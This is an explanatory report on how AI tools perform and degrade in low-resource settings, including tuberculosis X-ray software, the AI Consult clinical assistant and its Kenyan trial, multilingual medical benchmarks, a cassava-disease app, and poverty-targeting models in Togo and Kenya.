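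Other failures involve the format of an answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of several Claude models, found that some newer ones returned empty data or added extra wrapping around their output. Staff at a clinic would notice if this crashed their software, but not if the software treated an empty reply as "no warnings".

### New machines, new staff and worn parts

A clinic can also change the software's inputs by replacing its X-ray machine. Nzimande and colleagues calculated the threshold that CAD4TB needed to catch 90% of cases on each of five X-ray systems. The thresholds ranged only from 51 to 54 with version 6, but from 7 to 39 with version 7. If the machines caused that difference, a clinic that switched systems and kept the same threshold could miss many cases. Version 7, though more accurate, would then also be more sensitive to a change of machine.

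The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. Each system served different patients, and all the South African participants had their X-rays taken on one system that nobody in Lesotho used. The highest threshold, 39, came from a system with only 17 tuberculosis cases, so one or two unusual X-rays could have changed it a lot.

Staff changes can also lower performance. In the study of the cervical screening device SAKHI, the share of unusable images fell after midwives received more training. That share could rise again when trained midwives leave, as some of the Ghanaian telecentre staff did.

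Gradual wear is especially hard to notice in a small clinic. Suppose an average of ten people with tuberculosis come to the invented rural clinic each month, and the model finds nine of them. If a failing detector lowers the model's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, the model will find only six on average. But the number of patients varies, and even with a sound detector the clinic would find six or fewer in about one month in five, so a manager would have little reason to worry about one bad month, or even two.

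Over a full year at the lower sensitivity, the clinic would find about 72 cases instead of 108, a drop too large to be due to chance. But a real decline in tuberculosis could produce the same figures.

### A different mix of patients

As a screening programme finds and treats people with tuberculosis, active disease becomes rarer and healed scars become more common. Both changes make a larger share of its alarms false.

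The review by Chen and colleagues cites a South African comparison in which qXR's specificity was 87.3% for people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% for those who had. At those rates, qXR would produce about 152 false alarms per 1,000 people without active disease if 5% of them had had tuberculosis before, and about 202 if 15% had. The programme would send a third more healthy people for tests, even though the software, machine and threshold were the same.

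Early rounds of screening probably catch the most visible disease. Later rounds may then have a larger share of faint cases, which are harder to find, so the model's sensitivity would fall. A programme manager would see fewer cases and might conclude, partly correctly, that the programme was succeeding.

Migration, a new mine or an outbreak of another lung disease could change the mix of patients too. Outside medicine, a model that estimates household poverty from an old survey also becomes outdated as people's lives change.

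### When people stop using the tool

A tool can stay just as accurate and still help fewer patients because staff use it less. Suppose a nurse working alone recognises 50% of serious illnesses, and 90% with the help of a decision support tool. If she uses the tool in nine visits out of ten, she recognises 86% overall. If she uses it in only four out of ten, she recognises 66%. An audit of the tool's advice would not detect this decline, because it would cover only the visits in which she used the tool.

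She might also start to open it only when she already suspected something serious. It would then no longer catch the illnesses she had overlooked, which may be where it was most useful.

Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network that uses AI Consult, has twice replaced its decision support. Its earliest tool used fixed rules to give reminders for some common conditions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), such systems struggled to cover the variety of situations clinicians faced. The first version of AI Consult used a language model instead. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the tool, reports that a review of 100 outputs found many helpful and none harmful. But clinicians made limited use of it because they had to ask for help, which interrupted the visit. In early 2025, Penda developed a version that runs in the background during every visit.

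This example shows low use, but not necessarily declining use, since clinicians may never have adopted the first version. It also shows that good advice isn't enough to keep a tool in use, and that we can't learn much about how often anyone reads the advice by reviewing it.

Heavy use carries a different risk, because people may lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from a richer setting, in a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. After their centres introduced the software, doctors working without it found such growths in a smaller share of examinations than they had before. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

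The Kenyan trial report cites this study and warns that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode health workers' skills. The danger may be greater where power and internet connections are unreliable, because staff there work without the tool more often. If the nurse's unaided recognition rate fell from 50% to 40%, and she could use the tool in only four of every ten visits, she would recognise 60% of serious illnesses instead of 66%.

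A nurse who has never learned to read X-rays, though, has no such skill to lose. A tool might teach her something, as the Thai nurses hoped when they compared their own readings with the model's. The colonoscopy study doesn't show which effect is stronger in a rural clinic, because its participants were specialists doing a task they already knew well.

### Why most of the evidence is reconstructed

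Hardly any studies follow one deployed system over several years. Most measurements of degradation come from researchers who reanalysed old data to work out what had happened, or what would have happened with different software. Codlin and colleagues found only three earlier independent studies that compared successive versions of the tuberculosis products recommended by the World Health Organization. They note that programmes are unlikely to run two versions side by side, so researchers have to compare results before and after an update or use stored images. Research on other medical models has also relied on old records. For example, Guan and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis of how models that predict the risk of heart surgery lose accuracy.

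Such a reconstruction can't show how people would have reacted. Staff may notice a sudden change in referrals and correct the threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes a programme in Manila that adjusted its threshold as it went along. The harm in practice may therefore be smaller than the comparisons suggest, but it may also be larger, since places that keep good enough records for a study are probably better run than most.

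Even a national survey can leave large gaps in the data. The Lesotho survey that Nzimande and colleagues used listed 39,902 people. The team could not obtain X-rays for 1,236 of them, and another 33,284 had no laboratory result, mostly because the survey tested only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays. After a few more exclusions, 5,304 people (13%) remained.

The invented clinic would have even less evidence. If it had saved every X-ray, an investigator could see that the model's scores dropped in the month the technician replaced the detector. But the patients the model cleared after that never gave sputum samples, so the investigator could not tell how many had tuberculosis.

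## What happens when language-model assistants enter primary care clinics?

Unlike the invented clinic, Penda Health, the Nairobi network that uses AI Consult, keeps an electronic record of every visit and has staff who phone patients afterwards to ask how they are. Researchers used the records and calls to compare clinicians with and without the tool. They found that its advice was usually sound and that clinicians who had it wrote better notes, but they could not show that patients recovered more often.

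### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The officer types into the record during the visit. Each time she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs), the record system sends what she has written so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

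Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which the tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert, the child "would have just gone home."

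Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained her plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also showed red whenever a patient's history was incomplete. Penda relaxed that rule because following it would have changed officers' work too drastically, but kept red for missing vital signs.

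In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to open the language-model assistant. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the eight months, with training and support from colleagues. Some clinicians still skipped the assistant when a case looked familiar.

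Officers also told the researchers that the tool sometimes recommended drugs not sold in Kenya, or tests that clinics like theirs rarely do. It mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Internet failures delayed its answers, even though these clinics are better equipped than most in Kenya. The new version still needs an internet connection and reasonably complete notes.

### Fewer errors in the notes

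Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits from this period. OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to do a chart review, which means judging care afterwards from the written record alone. They read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

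The table gives the results from March onwards, after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 14 visits means a fall of about seven percentage points. If that is 13% of the original rate, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so the physicians still found one in about half of the visits where the clinician had the tool. By the same arithmetic, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29%.

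In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, running the model silently for clinicians without the tool as a comparison. This share started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the red alerts were leaving almost as many problems unresolved as those who didn't.

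Some clinicians may not have seen the alerts in time. Staff who watched visits found that the system had slowed as more people used it, and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the drugs. Penda sped up the software and coached clinicians to type during the visit. It also appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how many of their alerts went unresolved compared with their peers'. The rate of unresolved alerts then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

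Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits with a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. They may have learned to give better care, to write notes that avoided red alerts, or both.

It is hard to tell better care from better note-taking by reviewing charts. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and a physician may judge the same care more favourably if the notes are fuller. That could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but it explains the fall in wrong prescriptions less convincingly. The reviewing physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

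Patients reported similar outcomes with and without the tool. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. Penda reached only about 39% of patients. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received drugs that physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

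Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. However, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month, after several red alerts had appropriately recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. Pop-ups were unreliable at that stage, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

The benefits also came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was an obvious next step.

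### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). Recruitment began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and continued until 16 July. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

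The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed the reported events. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

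| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Average spending on antibiotics | $3.71 | $3.85 | $0.15 less (0.04 to 0.25) |

The odds of treatment failure are the number of patients whose treatment fails divided by the number whose treatment doesn't. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with the tool, and the range in brackets shows the values reasonably compatible with the data. For treatment failure, that range runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher odds, so the trial did not establish that the tool helped.

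The physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. This supports the earlier study's main finding, although it also relies on chart review.

Spending on antibiotics was lower with the tool, but not clearly because officers prescribed them less often. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. The saving of 15 cents per patient was larger than the 4 cents Penda paid for the model's answers, but the 4 cents excludes coaching, software development and the electronic record system. The researchers added the spending analysis after the trial, so it needs confirmation.

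The trial found no clear difference in how officers diagnosed or treated high blood pressure, used malaria drugs or identified malnourished children. Patients were equally satisfied. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time that the earlier study found had nearly disappeared.

### Why do the raw and adjusted figures disagree?

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The trial report does not explain the reversal, but differences in how the two groups were spread across clinics could explain it. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If Zimmerman patients were more likely to experience treatment failure regardless of who treated them, the group with the tool would have started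 at higher risk.

An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failure is common | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, where failure is rare | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

Patients treated with the tool do better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of them attended the clinic where failure was common. This is Simpson's paradox. The trial's main analysis is meant to avoid it by allowing each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate when comparing the two groups. In the earlier study, Penda split the clinicians within each clinic, which made such an imbalance less likely.

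The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it comes closer to comparing like with like. But it relies on a statistical model fitted to little data, with 196 failures among 103 officers, or fewer than two each on average. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these estimates are not independent of one another.

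News reports could easily give readers opposite impressions of the tool. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, which make the tool look slightly worse. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease" in failures, which is the reduction in the adjusted odds, and added that it was not statistically significant.

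### What clinicians did with red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts. They rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officers' responses unjustified in 716 cases, or about 72%. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of it. In most of those cases, the officer had probably corrected one problem and left another.

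Some officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for a drug, or the pharmacy running out. The physicians read the record and could not ask about such reasons. Even so, *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, an earlier review of the button-operated version, found a similar pattern. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%.

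The review of red alerts also covered only visits in which the model had raised one, so it cannot show how often the model displayed a green tick after an officer made a serious mistake.

### Why didn't good advice lead to measurably better health?

The simplest explanation, which the trial doesn't rule out, is that the tool doesn't help patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so better ratings for notes may not mean better care. The treatment of specific conditions hardly changed, and the raw failure rates were almost the same.

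A real benefit may also have been too small to detect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for on-screen advice. Many of the illnesses seen in primary care get better without treatment. The adjusted analysis estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer failures across Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, at a few cents per visit.

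The trial report attributes the trial's limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected, but the plan assumed a 2% failure rate among patients without the tool, and the observed rate was 2.0%. The plan was optimistic about how much the tool would reduce failures. A rough calculation from the plan's other assumptions suggests that detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take 35,000 to 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial report gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for detecting modest effects on rarer events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

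Two weeks may also be too short. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home and he had seemed well on day 14, the trial would have counted his visit as a success.

Penda's clinics may also have been too good already for the tool to improve results much. The network audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, and older automated reminders had already helped raise compliance with some guidelines from 40% to over 90%. However, physicians in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, so there was plenty of room to improve care, though less to improve an outcome that 98% of patients already achieved. A worse-run network might benefit more, but would also be less likely to have the electronic records and steady connection that the tool needs.

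The remaining explanation is that good advice did not change officers' behavior enough. This has the most direct evidence, since the physicians approved of most red-alert advice but disapproved of most of the officers' responses to it. In the first study, the effect on treatment errors became clear only after Penda fixed the software and started coaching. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to increase use, because the researchers wanted to test the tool under routine conditions.

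Some officers without the tool had probably also learned from it. Many had used the button-operated version in 2024, and the trial recruited from a network where half the clinicians had just spent eleven weeks with the new version. If their habits had already improved, the groups would differ less even if the tool worked.

These explanations can all be partly true, and the published results can't establish how much each contributed. Researchers could check whether failures were concentrated among patients whose red alerts went unresolved. If they weren't, persuading officers to follow more of the advice might improve the notes without helping many patients.

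Newer models probably give better advice than GPT-4o, so the trial doesn't measure what current models could do. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because slower models answered too late in the visit to be useful. How much a better model would help depends on why the effect was small. If officers ignore even sound advice, raising the share of safe advice from 92% to 98% may change little. But if they ignore it because too many alerts are trivial, a more selective model could help a lot. Njeri said the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

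### What the African benchmarks predicted

Before these studies, most evidence on language models in African healthcare came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. *AfriMed-QA* (2024) collected 15,000 English-language questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries and tested 30 models. The models scored clearly lower on its multiple-choice questions than on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Small models that could run on cheap devices struggled to pass, and models adapted for medicine did worse than general ones.

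Later tests compared the models with local clinicians on vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. Rutunda and colleagues took 506 questions from Rwandan community health workers and had experts rate the answers given by five models and by local doctors and nurses. GPT-4o averaged 4.48 out of 5, and all five models scored higher than the doctors and nurses.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 vignettes written by Kenyan nurses. The models' average scores for agreement with medical guidelines ranged from 4.25 to 4.72, while the doctors averaged 2.86. The gap was even wider in the scores for leaving out critical information.

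The comparison favoured the models in several ways. The researchers instructed each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors, most of whom had less than a year's experience, wrote by hand as if advising a nurse, and could reasonably leave out what a nurse would already know. Their answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Raters who valued thoroughness would prefer the models' answers. Raters could also often guess which answers came from a computer, and agreement between them was mostly weak.

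Still, these tests predicted part of what happened at Penda. GPT-4o did well on the Rwandan questions, and Kenyan physicians later approved of most of its red-alert advice. But a vignette gives the model all the relevant facts, and the test ends when the model answers. In a clinic, the model can use only what the officer has typed, and the officer must then act on its answer. Rutunda and colleagues warned that good answers might not benefit patients if health workers did not follow them.

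Benchmarks also compare a model with a clinician working alone. Penda needed to know how much better a clinician does with the model than without it, and a large gap between the model's score and the clinician's doesn't measure that.

### Other languages and smaller models

Penda's clinicians write their notes in English, so the trial provides little evidence about tools that patients or community health workers would use in their own languages. Rutunda and colleagues also tested five models on 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. Four models' scores fell by an average of only 0.15 points and were still higher than the clinicians' scores. The fifth, the medical model Meditron, produced unusable answers.

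*HealMed* (2026) found the same divide with newer models. It tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, after bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On multiple-choice and similar questions, average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The drop in Thai was 5.9 points, about the same as in Japanese and Chinese.

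Models with the same average accuracy can perform very differently across languages. The researchers compared each model's mean accuracy in six widely used languages with its mean in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. For the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap ranged from 1.9 to 5.5 points. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, had the same overall accuracy of about 65%, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points. A ministry therefore could not rely on overall accuracy to choose between them for use in Zulu. Most of the open models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

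Small models matter most for clinics with poor internet because they can run on an ordinary computer without a connection. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and nearby countries. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. A correct answer scored 2, a partial one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0 and a harmful one −1.

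| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models that run locally | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One large commercial model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

One medical model returned nothing for most of the Hausa questions, and another model often answered in Swahili, an unrelated language. Confident wrong answers are more dangerous than these obvious failures because a person seeking advice may follow them. The scorers initially labelled 38% of the small models' Hausa answers harmful, but disagreed about whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency should count. After the researchers settled on a rule, the figure was 25%, compared with 5% in English.

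These percentages are imprecise because there were only 128 answers in total. The second scorer gave the small models an average of 0.18 in Hausa, while the first gave them a figure just below zero. But both scorers found a wide gap between the small models and the commercial one, so the evidence for that gap is stronger than for any exact rate of harm.

The results point to a drawback of one fix suggested for the invented clinic, software that runs offline. An X-ray model might be just as accurate offline, but running a language model offline could mean replacing a large commercial system with a small one. A nurse who typed her questions in Hausa might then get quick answers that are wrong much more often.

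## Do the same failures appear in farming, welfare and schools?

Much of the research on how AI fails in low-resource settings comes from medicine, but similar failures have appeared where governments and charities use models in these settings to diagnose crop diseases, choose who receives aid and teach mathematics. The biggest difference is who finds out about an error and when.

### Crop disease on a phone

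Software that diagnoses crop disease from photographs of leaves fails in much the same way as software that reads X-rays. *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016) describes a model trained on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs covering 38 combinations of crop and condition. The model was right 99.35% of the time on PlantVillage photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but only 31.4% of the time on photographs from other sources.

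Guessing would have scored 2.6%, so the model had learned something about disease. Growers usually know which crop they have planted. When the researchers limited the choice to conditions of the right crop, the model was still wrong more than half the time in one test, with an accuracy of 47.8% compared with 27.3% for guessing.

Much of the drop comes from how the photographs were taken. According to *PlantDoc* (2019), PlantVillage's images come from laboratory setups, while a picture from a field may show several leaves in uneven light against a cluttered background. *LeafGAN* (2020) cites another study in which accuracy fell from 99.5% on laboratory images to about 33% on field images. The problem persists in recent models small enough to run on a phone. *TinyCNN* (2026) mapped which parts of each image most influenced a model's answer. When accuracy fell sharply on natural photographs,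 the most influential parts had shifted from the leaf to the background.

The developers of Nuru, a free app for African farmers, avoided part of this problem by training their model on 2,756 photographs of cassava leaves from fields in coastal Tanzania. Cassava is a root crop and a staple food across much of Africa. The app works offline and checks for two viral diseases, mosaic and brown streak, and for damage by green mites.

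In *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (2020), Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues tested the app on 50 plants. Several of the researchers worked for the institutions that built it. On single leaves from affected plants, Nuru recognised mosaic disease 59% of the time, mite damage 56% and brown streak 21%. It recognised mosaic disease on 83% of leaves with intermediate symptoms but only 37% of leaves with mild ones.

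Some leaves on a sick plant look healthy, so the team tried basing each diagnosis on six leaves from the same plant. Accuracy rose to 93% for mosaic disease and mite damage, and to 73% for brown streak. The app now recommends checking six leaves.

Checking more leaves also makes a false alarm more likely. Nuru correctly cleared 27 of 30 leaves from healthy plants. If one flagged leaf out of six is enough to count a plant as infected, and errors on different leaves are independent, the app would wrongly flag about 47% of healthy plants (1 − 0.9⁶). The study had only five healthy plants, too few to test this estimate. Farmers control these viruses partly by pulling up infected plants, so a false alarm could lead them to destroy healthy ones.

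The choice of phone also mattered, as it did in cervical screening. On 170 test photographs, the 2018 version of Nuru scored 54% on a Huawei phone and 30% on a Samsung. The 2020 version scored 62% to 68% on five phones, and doubled the old score on the only model the team tested both times. An update can therefore make a tool less sensitive to the camera, although the X-ray software updates described earlier caused problems.

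Mrisho and colleagues gave the same photographs to six groups of ten people, including extension officers, who advise farmers:

| | Photographs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained in cassava diseases | 86% |
| Nuru, 2020 version | 65% |
| Trained extension officers | 49% |
| Nuru, 2018 version | 40% |
| Untrained extension officers | 32% |
| Trained farmers | 23% |
| Untrained researchers | 21% |
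| Untrained farmers | 12% |

Nuru did much better than the people it was meant to help. But the test photographs came from the same part of Tanzania as the training data, and the team pointed the phones at a laptop screen, so the scores are weak evidence of how the app would perform in other countries or on other cassava varieties. The study also did not measure whether farmers who used the app harvested more. Users learned very little from Nuru. Kenyan extension officers who had just completed a training course scored 49.9% before using the app for two weeks and 50.5% afterwards.

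### Predicting who is poor

Governments that want to help their poorest citizens have difficulty finding them where few people have payslips or tax records. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). These tests estimate a household's spending from things that are easier to check, such as its roof, its toilet and whether it owns a radio. A survey records both spending and these items for several thousand households, and officials use a statistical model fitted to the results to estimate spending for everyone else.

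When COVID-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of household possessions. It launched Novissi, a programme that sent emergency cash by mobile phone, at first to informal workers around the capital. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* how they helped extend the programme to the rural poor.

Researchers first identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, using satellite-based wealth estimates that cover the country in squares 2.4 km wide. They then surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone, estimated how poor each one was, and trained a model to predict poverty from records of phone use. The programme used the model to score the other subscribers in those cantons and paid those ranked poorest.

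There was enough money for 29% of the people in these areas. The researchers calculated how many of the poorest 29% each method would have wrongly left out:

| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest people left out |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
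| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal occupations, Novissi's original rule | 78% |

The model beat every other method available at the time but still missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify. The original rule did worse than random choice because it was designed for city workers who had lost their income in a lockdown. In a separate nationwide simulation, targeting by phone records missed 50% of the poorest people and an up-to-date proxy means test missed 37%, but Togo couldn't have run such a test in time.

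The reference standard was also weak. Spending is hard to measure by phone, so the researchers treated the result of a short proxy means test as the truth, although it captured only about 48% of the variation in household spending.

Many people never signed up, so the model's scores could not help them. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the poorest people signed up at the same rates and the model then selected 47% of those who succeeded, about 14% of the poorest would have been paid. A perfect model would have raised that only to 29%. These totals are rough because the steps overlap in reality, but the pattern resembles the one in eye screening, where most patients were lost at steps that didn't involve the model.

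Aiken and colleagues also found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. They checked only households whose phone records they could match. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so a programme using a fair model could still reach far fewer women than men.

### How quickly do poverty models go out of date?

In Togo, when either the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of chosen recipients who were actually poor fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the model's whole advantage over choosing recipients by area. Models do even worse when moved to another country. Blumenstock (2018), in *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, found that the same method could estimate wealth in both Rwanda and Afghanistan, but a model trained in one country could not be used in another.

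Ordinary proxy means tests also become less accurate over time. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock used repeated surveys from six low- and middle-income countries and found that accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year. Programmes typically update their models every five to eight years, so at a steady rate of decline they would lose about 8 to 15 points of accuracy before each update.

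Models that estimate poverty from a family's possessions can become less accurate over time for two reasons. In model decay, the link between possessions and poverty changes, for example because radios become cheap. In data decay, the government's record of a family is out of date, for example because the family has since had another child or sold its motorbike. Retraining on a new survey fixes model decay, but fixing data decay requires officials to collect everyone's details again.

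Knowing a family may be a better guide to its prospects than a list of its possessions. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) compared a proxy means test in Burkina Faso with asking communities to identify their poorest households. At first the test was 14% more accurate. According to *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022), the communities' choices were more accurate one year later, partly because the communities had given more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

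### Kenya's health insurance premiums

Poverty models are usually used to decide who receives money, but since October 2024 Kenya has used one to set how much people pay for public health insurance. Under the new Social Health Authority (SHA), people without a formal job owe 2.75% of their income. About 83% of workers are in the informal economy, so the authority estimates their income from 43 facts about the household.

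Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya* describes how the newsroom rebuilt the model with the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. The authority had disclosed the 43 variables, the type of formula and the survey behind it, but not each variable's weight. The journalists fitted the formula to 80% of the households in the 2021 survey and tested it on the rest. Its estimates were correct for 16% of the poorest households and too high for 80% of them. They were too low for more than 60% of the richest households.

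Suppose three families have the same iron roof, pit latrine and radio, but earn 12,000, 24,000 and 36,000 shillings a month. The model cannot tell them apart, so its best estimate for each is the average, 24,000. All three are charged 660 shillings a month, although the poorest should pay 330 and the richest 990.

The system is both AI, as press reports called it, and the kind of rigid formula that critics of means testing often describe. Its weights were learned from survey data using linear regression, one of the simplest forms of machine learning, and they stay fixed until someone fits the formula to a new survey. A more complicated method would not necessarily have helped. IDinsight, a consultancy that reviewed the system, proposed a two-stage model with extra rules, but in the journalists' tests that model put 47% of low-income households in the correct payment band, compared with 54%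 for the simple formula.

The model's inputs were a deeper problem. A World Bank blog post on estimating poverty points out that housing and possessions change slowly, so after a shock a family may be much poorer while the model's inputs look the same. A better algorithm can't recover information missing from its inputs. IDinsight's report, finished days before the launch, warned that the survey predated several economic shocks and included few very poor households. It called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households".

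Officials also had to decide which errors to tolerate, and retraining would not have changed that choice. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the journalists that the government chose to assess richer households correctly even if that meant overcharging poorer ones. The Elephant quotes him as reasoning that rich people would never report paying too little, while poor people could appeal.

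The investigation's reconstructed weights may differ from the real ones, and applicants may describe their homes differently from the way survey staff would. The journalists also did not compare the formula with other ways of setting premiums. The previous scheme charged informal workers a flat 500 shillings a month, which was also hard on the poor. The authority says its tool is equitable and protects low-income households, as Nyambura (2026) reports in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*.

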